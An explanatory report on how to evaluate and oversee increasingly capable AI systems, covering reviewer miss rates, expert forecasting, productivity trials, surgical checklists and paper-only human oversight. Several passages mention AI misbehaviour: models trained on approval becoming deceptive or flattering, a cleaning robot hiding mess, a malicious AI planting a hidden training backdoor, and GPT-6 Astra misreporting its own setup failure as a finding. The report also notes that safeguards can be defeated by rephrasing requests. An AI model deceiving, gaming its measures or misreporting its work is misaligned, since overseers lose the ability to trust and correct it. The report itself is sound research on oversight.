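# Rigorous evaluation methods for overseeing increasingly capable AI systems

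## What does overseeing an AI system involve?

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work, abilities and tendencies well enough to correct, restrict or stop it. Most of the systems that raise hard oversight questions today run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose, computer code or instructions for other software. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, search the web or run programs over many steps with little human involvement. The overseers include developers who decide whether to release a new model, the hospitals or companies that use it, outside testers and regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

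In practice, overseeing an AI system consists of monitoring it and intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of human oversight on these two activities and gives the example of a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient intervenes in real time. A system designer may track the tool's performance over many patients and retrain it if it gets worse, and a compliance officer may order retraining based on patient reports. According to the paper, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. Without those conditions, an organisation can end up making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means to do so.

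### Outputs, capabilities, propensities and safeguards

A radiologist who reads one report from an AI system judges an output, which can be a single answer, a piece of code or an action. A hospital considering buying the system has to judge a capability, meaning what the system can do and how well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions" to its definition of capabilities. This matters because a model that fails a task under one set of instructions may succeed under another.

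A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, contrasts what a model "can" do with what it "wants" to do, though "wants" need not imply real desires. It gives the example of a very powerful model that could create new pandemic viruses but never does. Some developers now report on propensities separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use. It tests for one of them, dishonesty, by checking whether the model's outputs contradict what the model has learned.

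A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Judging a safeguard means finding out how often it fails to prevent harm, including when someone is trying to defeat it. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes defeat current safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

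Evidence about one of these four things rarely settles another. A thousand good outputs show little about what a model could do for a user with worse intentions, and a test that reveals a dangerous capability doesn't show whether the model would use it unprompted. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a danger threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The case for releasing those models then rested largely on the safeguards, and further capability tests could not show whether the safeguards worked.

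### Opinion, checklists, tests and proofs

The oldest way to judge any of these is expert opinion, a knowledgeable person's conclusion reached without a procedure that someone else could repeat to get the same answer. A checklist is a fixed list of items that a reviewer confirms one at a time. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1, which outside evaluators can use to show that they had enough independence, access and transparency to do their work. In subjective review, a person reads or uses the system's work and rates it by their own impression. Developers also use such ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model toward the answers that people rate highly. A rater's blind spots can therefore end up in the model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for human approval can make models deceptive or flattering.

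More systematic methods are meant to depend less on any one person's impression. Testing means giving the system set tasks and scoring the results by a rule fixed in advance. A standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. According to Apollo Research, red-teaming can show that a behaviour exists, while a benchmark estimates how often it occurs on a given set of cases. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a system, or an argument about it, meets a precisely stated requirement.

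### How a system can exceed its overseers

People who talk about AI "outpacing" its overseers often conflate at least three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An AI system's work may be too hard for a person to check. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, describes this case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether something is wrong, they can fix the fault and try again. A system smarter than its overseer may do things too complex for the overseer to understand, with flaws too subtle to catch, so the overseer can no longer correct it this way. In late 2025 Hubinger thought this had not yet really happened. Some records had grown so long that reviewers wanted a model's help to read them, but Hubinger thought the problem was their length, and that people could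 still understand the work.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues studied public code projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed held steady at about 80%. But reviewers wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level on those changes, and to 36%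 on changes with detectable AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and cleaner code might also attract fewer of them. Still, anyone who tracked only whether a review had taken place would have seen hardly any change.

AI systems are also opaque, so a reviewer may understand an output without knowing why the system produced it. A language model's behaviour emerges from training, which sets billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of instructions. This matters more for future outputs than for the current one, because a good result reached for an unknown reason is weak evidence of how the system will behave in new situations. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which auditors would question research staff about their own work, as in a thesis defence. Even then, staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, on the grounds that the whole industry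 lacks that understanding.

More reviewers would help with the volume of work but not much with work that none of them can follow, and neither extra staff nor extra expertise makes a model's internals readable. These problems also make one another worse. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If that holds in ordinary work, people who delegate tasks because there are too many may later find the same tasks too hard to check.

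### When checking is easier than doing

The case for human oversight of very capable systems relies on the fact that people can often judge work they could not produce. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Computer science formalizes this idea with a class of problems called NP. A computer canquickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly. This comparison offers only limited support for human oversight, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

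Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same flaw.

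In many cases, checking work is no easier than doing it. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to verify as to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Checking also gets harder when the maker of the work has a reason to hide something. Leike concedes this and imagines a malicious AI that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers who fear that a program is dangerous also cannot run it to see what happens, and might do better to rewrite it from scratch.

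How hard a review is depends largely on what the reviewer has to establish. Confirming a reported security hole in a program is usually manageable. Confirming that the program has no holes is harder because that claim, like most safety claims, covers every possible input, and an attacker needs only one that works.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases makes code almost as easy to check. In both cases, someone has already done the hard work of establishing what a correct answer looks like.

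### What a reviewer's records leave out

Measuring how good a reviewer is requires ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the person or tool being tested. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs from an AI system, of which 20 are bad. The reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad outputs they accept, and their false alarm rate is the share of good outputs they reject. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer rejects 49 of the 980 good outputs. A reviewer who catches 70% of the bad outputs misses 6 of them, while one who catches 30% misses 14.

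| | Catches 70% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 70% |
| Bad outputs rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Bad outputs passed | 6 | 14 |
| Good outputs rejected | 49 | 49 |
| Total rejected | 63 | 55 |
| Total approved | 937 | 945 |

The weaker reviewer lets through more than twice as many bad outputs, but the logs record only the number of rejections, which is 63 for one reviewer and 55 for the other. Chance alone would typically change the number of false alarms by about seven from one batch to the next, so a manager reading the two logs would have no good reason to prefer either reviewer.

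Rechecking the rejected outputs would show that the weaker reviewer found 6 real faults, but not how many it missed. A reviewer that caught every fault but had the same 5% false alarm rate would leave almost exactly the same record if its batch contained only 6 bad outputs, with 6 real faults and about 50 false alarms. Any missed faults are among the approved outputs, which nobody has checked.

One way to measure a reviewer's miss rate is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Another is to give a random sample of approved outputs a slower and more expensive check. The sample has to be large, because a hundred approvals from the weaker reviewer would contain one or two bad outputs on average, and a hundred from the stronger reviewer would contain fewer than one. Both methods require someone who can tell a good output from a bad one. No one can do this for work beyond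 every available expert, so researchers study the problem in experiments known as sandwiching, which use tasks where experts can still supply the answers. Experiments on human reviewers also need tasks with known answers to measure a miss rate.

The same terms apply to tests of whole systems, where a miss is a dangerous system that the test passes as safe. A developer has few chances to learn how often these tests miss, because it releases only a few major models a year.

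### From scalable oversight to a science of evaluations

Researchers first described the difficulty as a lack of time for thorough evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) called this problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Training requires many trials, and nobody can spend hours on each, so the designers use a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible. That measure doesn't always match what the user cares about, and a robot trained on it may learn to hide the mess. One remedy the paper proposed was to assess the work thoroughly only on rare occasions and have the system learn which quicker measures predict the thorough assessment, and when.

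In that example, a person could still do the full check if given enough time. Later definitions don't include this assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills needed for a task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that supervision becomes difficult when an agent acts either faster than a person can review or outside what the reviewer knows.

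In January 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* argued that evaluations of AI models were already influencing serious decisions, including whether to release a model, before their methods were reliable enough. A company that stood to lose a lot of money from an unfavourable result might challenge it in court, and the challenge might succeed. In one of the paper's examples, just relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could change a model's accuracy by about five percentage points.

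Apollo Research said a science of evaluations needs to answer two questions: whether a test measures the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the result. It compared the field to early aviation, when pioneers were mostly trying to keep aeroplanes in the air, and contrasted it with the period after about 1960, when safety standards began to rely on statistical analysis. A mature science of evaluations might support a claim such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10000" in normal use. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that there were no standardised external audits to check whether developers followed their frameworks.

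## When does expert opinion about AI systems go wrong?

When a safety framework sets no numerical limit on risk, someone still has to decide whether the evidence about a model is good enough, and that person usually relies on expert opinion. These opinions are broad judgments that a model can't yet do a certain job, that it makes a team faster, or that a dangerous ability is still years away. Experts have a mixed record on such judgments. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

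### Conditions for reliable intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of experts' intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein admired it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough for a person to learn its patterns, and the expert must have had long practice with timely feedback. Firefighters can meet both conditions, because fires behave in fairly consistent ways and the results of a bad decision soon show. Stock pickers can't, because the signs that precede gains also precede losses. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure when they aren't.

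AI assessment meets the first condition only in part. Scores on many benchmarks have followed fairly steady trends, which experts can learn, but knowledge of any particular model soon goes out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a model by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, managed tasks of about twelve.

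Experts get faster and clearer feedback on some questions than on others. An engineer who trusts a faulty program may find out the same day, while someone who forecasts a benchmark score waits months. Even then the result can be imprecise. METR's test contained so few very long tasks that the twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. People who estimate how much time AI saves them see how long a task took with AI, but never how long the same task would have taken without it.

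### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a trial that supplied this missing comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because of this random assignment, neither task difficulty nor the developers' preferences should have favoured either the tasks where AI was allowed or those where it wasn't.

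Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when AI was allowed, while the developers believed it had taken 48. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

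METR (2026) gives the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. The trial covered only a few people, working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The finding about the developers' opinions is more robust. They had years of practice at the work and had just done the tasks themselves, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong.

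### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and took the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Some readers took the first result as proof of an 18% boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this and had called its own data too compromised to be reliable.

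The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A developer with ten tasks like that, and ten that take four hours either way, would need 60 hours with AI instead of 240, a saving of 75%. If the developer submitted only the second ten, the trial would show no saving.

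METR therefore thinks its raw figures probably understate the benefit. The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

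A developer who claimed a 20% time saving in both years would have been wrong in early 2025 and perhaps about right a year later, without having learned anything in between. Developers' beliefs also influenced which tasks they submitted, which distorted the experiment meant to test those beliefs. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that participants do not choose.

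Researchers have had similar problems outside software. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how access to AI changes human performance, most often on biology or biological risk. The interviewees described models that changed partway through a study, participants whose skill with AI kept changing, and difficulty finding a comparison group that hadn't already been exposed to AI. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with worst-case misuse. So the trials that could correct expert opinion about dangerous uses are also getting harder to run.

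### Forecasts were mostly too slow

A forecast that names a number and a date can be checked against what happened. Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

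Some forecasts about AI have missed by a wide margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

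The superforecasters' result suggests that general forecasting skill may not make up for a lack of experience with AI. Their record comes largely from politics and world affairs, where it often helps to assume that next year will look like this one. That assumption may have hurt their AI forecasts, though we can't tell from Todd's scores whether it did.

Todd's own errors are easier to explain. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held. Todd also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Kahneman and Klein would expect an expert to improve in this way when there is a pattern to learn and results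 arrive within months.

Not every forecast needs to be adjusted upwards. Todd chose which predictions to score, and other tallies give different results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The one big miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

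Other forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. The scenario *AI 2027* described an exceptionally fast takeoff. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Its figure for September 2026 was $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Adjusting every expert forecast toward faster progress would therefore have made some of them worse.

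People can also be overconfident when they forecast AI progress. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on questions about AI's future. If people judged their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of those intervals would contain the right answer. On one question about competitive programming, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell that the group was overconfident years before learning the answer, and he found the same pattern on every question.

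Cotra's experience suggests that a careful forecast can quickly become outdated. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would manage software tasks of about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By 5 March that forecast looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. A developer who had scheduled its safeguards around the top of the January range would have needed a new schedule within two months.

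### Where expert judgement does better

Experts have done much better when they judge finished work in their own field. In a first round of tests at Epoch AI, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks from the staff's own jobs, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got one attempt per task, with no human help and roughly the information a new employee would have. Staff then graded the results against the standard they apply to one another.

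The graders in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found faults that would be easy to miss in a polished report. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who runs such experiments for a living knows to suspect the setup first. The graders also recognized good work, and dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

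*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in the November round met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that top Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark scores. In the first round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. Epoch's standard is its own, and a handful of tasks at one organisation can't represent all office work. But the index alone would not have shown that its two highest-ranked models still fall short of that standard.

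The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a similar method for freelance work. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. They judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark began.

Grading by hand is slow. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge could apply experts' standards to the sources that AI models cite when they answer questions about the news. Senior experts explained how they judged sources, and the researchers turned the explanations into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards independently and agreed well enough to suggest that the standards were clear. The researchers then adjusted the AI judge until it reproduced the experts'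 labels, and tested it on examples they had set aside.

For comparison, two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote their own scoring rules from a short description of the task. The researchers measured how well each judge matched the experts in spotting bad sources, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

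A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because bad sources may be uncommon. If two judges each flagged a random 20% of sources, they would still agree 68% of the time. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code working alone.

The gap is large, but the comparison favored the guided judge. The unguided agents never saw the experts' labels and had only one round of revision. The experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source, which gave an advantage to a judge built on those standards. Even the guided judge agreed only loosely with experts on which whole answers had the better sourcing, with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth,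 and that a different panel might have set different targets. Their result shows that a machine can apply experts' standards at scale once someone has written them down, but it can't show that the standards are right.

### What experts can settle

An expert's opinion can settle whether a finished piece of work meets the standards of a field, provided the expert can follow the work and point to faults that colleagues can confirm. Experts are also the right people to set those standards. For example, a toxicologist can judge whether a model's advice about an overdose is sound and write down what sound advice must include.

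A toxicologist has no special insight into how much an AI model would help an untrained poisoner. That depends on how people perform with and without the model, and the developers in METR's study couldn't judge such a difference even in their own work. Forecasts of when models will reach some ability are more useful because forecasting can improve with practice, but they need wide ranges and frequent revision. They can inform a plan for introducing safeguards, but establishing that a model about to be released lacks the ability requires testing.

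Expert opinion is least reliable on whether a model will do something seriously harmful on rare occasions. If a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses, an expert who has used it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never having seen the failure. An expert who hasn't seen it can't tell from that experience whether the model fails rarely or never.

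## What do checklists catch, and what do they miss?

A checklist turns warnings from people who have seen a failure into steps that others must confirm, so people can guard against failures they have never seen themselves. It helps most when people know what to do but sometimes forget because they are tired, interrupted or in a hurry. But nobody can write an item for a failure that no one has noticed yet, so a team can complete every step and still encounter such a failure.

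Researchers have tested checklists most thoroughly in surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the incision, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the end, a nurse confirms the count of sponges and needles so that none is left inside the patient. Most modern hospitals already required most of these steps before they adopted the checklist.

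### Two studies of the same checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and rural Tanzania, and compared patients treated before and after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The share of patients for whom staff completed all six basic steps tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

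Results from individual hospitals suggest that the improvement had more than one cause. At a hospital in one of the poorer countries, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist was preventing lapses. But at a hospital in a richer country, staff did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, so the six steps can't explain why complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The items that make team members talk to each other might explain it, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't account for the improvement, but staff knew about the project whether or not they were observed.

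Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (P = 0.07, or 0.13 in a model that also adjusted for neighbourhood income).

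| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Outpatient cases | about 10% | about 61% |
| Evidence that staff followed the steps | Study records of six steps | Hospitals' own reports |

### Why the results differ

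In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, objected that the Ontario study was too small to confirm the improvement it measured. The arithmetic supports him. A simple comparison would need nearly 300,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, and Ontario had fewer than 110,000. But the study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist almost certainly did not reduce deaths in Ontario by as much as it appeared to in the eight hospitals.

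The patients were also different, since a fifth of Ontario's operations were on eyes, and hardly anyone dies from those. That is only part of the explanation, because even among Ontario's inpatients, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. Hospitals that already do most of the steps have less to gain from a reminder, so a better comparison may be with the four hospitals in high-income countries in the 2009 study, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could also be due to chance.

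Gawande also suspected that many Ontario teams weren't really using the list, and compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. After a similar mandate in the UK, hospitals reported near-universal adoption, but observers saw staff follow the critical elements in 9% of cases. Gawande's objection that three months was too soon to expect results is weaker, because the Ontario comparison covered the fourth to sixth months after adoption, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer periods.

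Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor use might explain their result, but also suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit. Surgery tends to get safer over time, and hospitals that improve are more likely to publish. The two sides debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that the only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, had found fewer complications but no statistically significant reduction in deaths. Alex Haynes and Gawande cited South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in the state's other hospitals. But the programme was voluntary, so the hospitals that completed it might have improved anyway.

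Scotland's results are harder to dismiss. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of later studies, reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. But the checklist was part of a national safety strategy, so the figure doesn't isolate the checklist's effect. Most likely, the checklist helps where teams have lapses to correct and actually use it, and requiring hospitals to report its use guarantees neither condition. Even Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep it, mainly because it improves teamwork.

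### When the list becomes the target

Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) watched 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital that worked under the Ontario rule. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon made the first cut. They told the researchers the team never did the final debriefing, yet the form always showed it as done. If a tick was missing, a nurse could be told to fix the error weeks later, and some nurses believed they couldn't close a patient's chart without answering "yes".

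This could happen without anyone there being careless about patients, because the hospital had to report a percentage that could affect its funding and nobody audited the figure. Ticking a box is easier than persuading a reluctant surgeon to stop for a debriefing, so the percentage rose without the debriefings.

The gap can be large even without Ontario's reporting rule. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video. On average, staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they may have missed some silent checks. But saying the items aloud is much of the checklist's purpose, because it lets the rest of the team catch a mistake.

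An AI developer would face the same temptation. If a customer or regulator asks whether a person approves every code change, the easiest way to comply is to approve changes faster. Developers can also see from a published list which risks outsiders will ask about, and their staff may neglect the others.

### What an AI management certificate covers

AI developers can already obtain a certificate for how they manage risk. In December 2023, two international standards bodies published *Information technology* (2023), a standard usually called ISO/IEC 42001. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and the effects of its systems, run internal audits, and have senior managers review the results. Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with an annual audit to check that the organisation still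 meets the standard.

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) prohibits certifiers from advising a client on its AI management system or carrying out the client's internal audits, to keep them from auditing their own work. It also sets minimum technical knowledge for audit teams.

These auditors examine the organisation, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate confirms that the organisation has an audited process for finding and treating risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard also leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to law, contracts and circumstances. Two developers could therefore both be certified while accepting very different levels of risk, provided each followed its own procedure.

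Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products, but point out that the standard doesn't address whether staff understand what they are building. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification doesn't automatically mean a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The paper contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that calls for evidence about a system's technical properties, such as reliability and security.

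Processes can also miss a danger because they start too late. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model to the public don't cover a model that staff are already using internally, and Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models at that stage. US banking supervisors have long experience and detailed guidance on managing the risks of models, but that guidance doesn't fill the gap, because its 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving."

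### Human oversight on paper

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their outputs, and disregard or reverse those outputs. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These demands are sensible, but it is much easier to check that a system has a stop button than that its overseer understands it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't specify well how much an overseer has to understand. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, adds that the law can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when to do so.

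Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where an organisation has a reviewer and a record of each review, but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to reach an independent judgement. The record then shows little about whether anyone could have caught or stopped a harmful action.

Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data on how common this is. But the Copenhagen study shows how much a record can differ from the work it describes, and there are signs of something similar in AI development. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a formal review held steady while reviewers wrote far fewer comments.

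Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring reviewing power directly. An organisation would track how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system or refer a case to someone senior, and how many planted errors they find. It would also guarantee reviewers a minimum time, give them the underlying evidence, and decide in advance which failures would halt a release.

Planted errors are the most informative of these measures. Reviewers can inflate their review time by leaving a case open, and they can meet an expected override rate by rejecting good work. It's harder to fake finding an error when they don't know which cases contain one. But a high score shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the organisation thought to plant. They could miss an unfamiliar kind of failure without the test revealing it.

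### What a list is still good for

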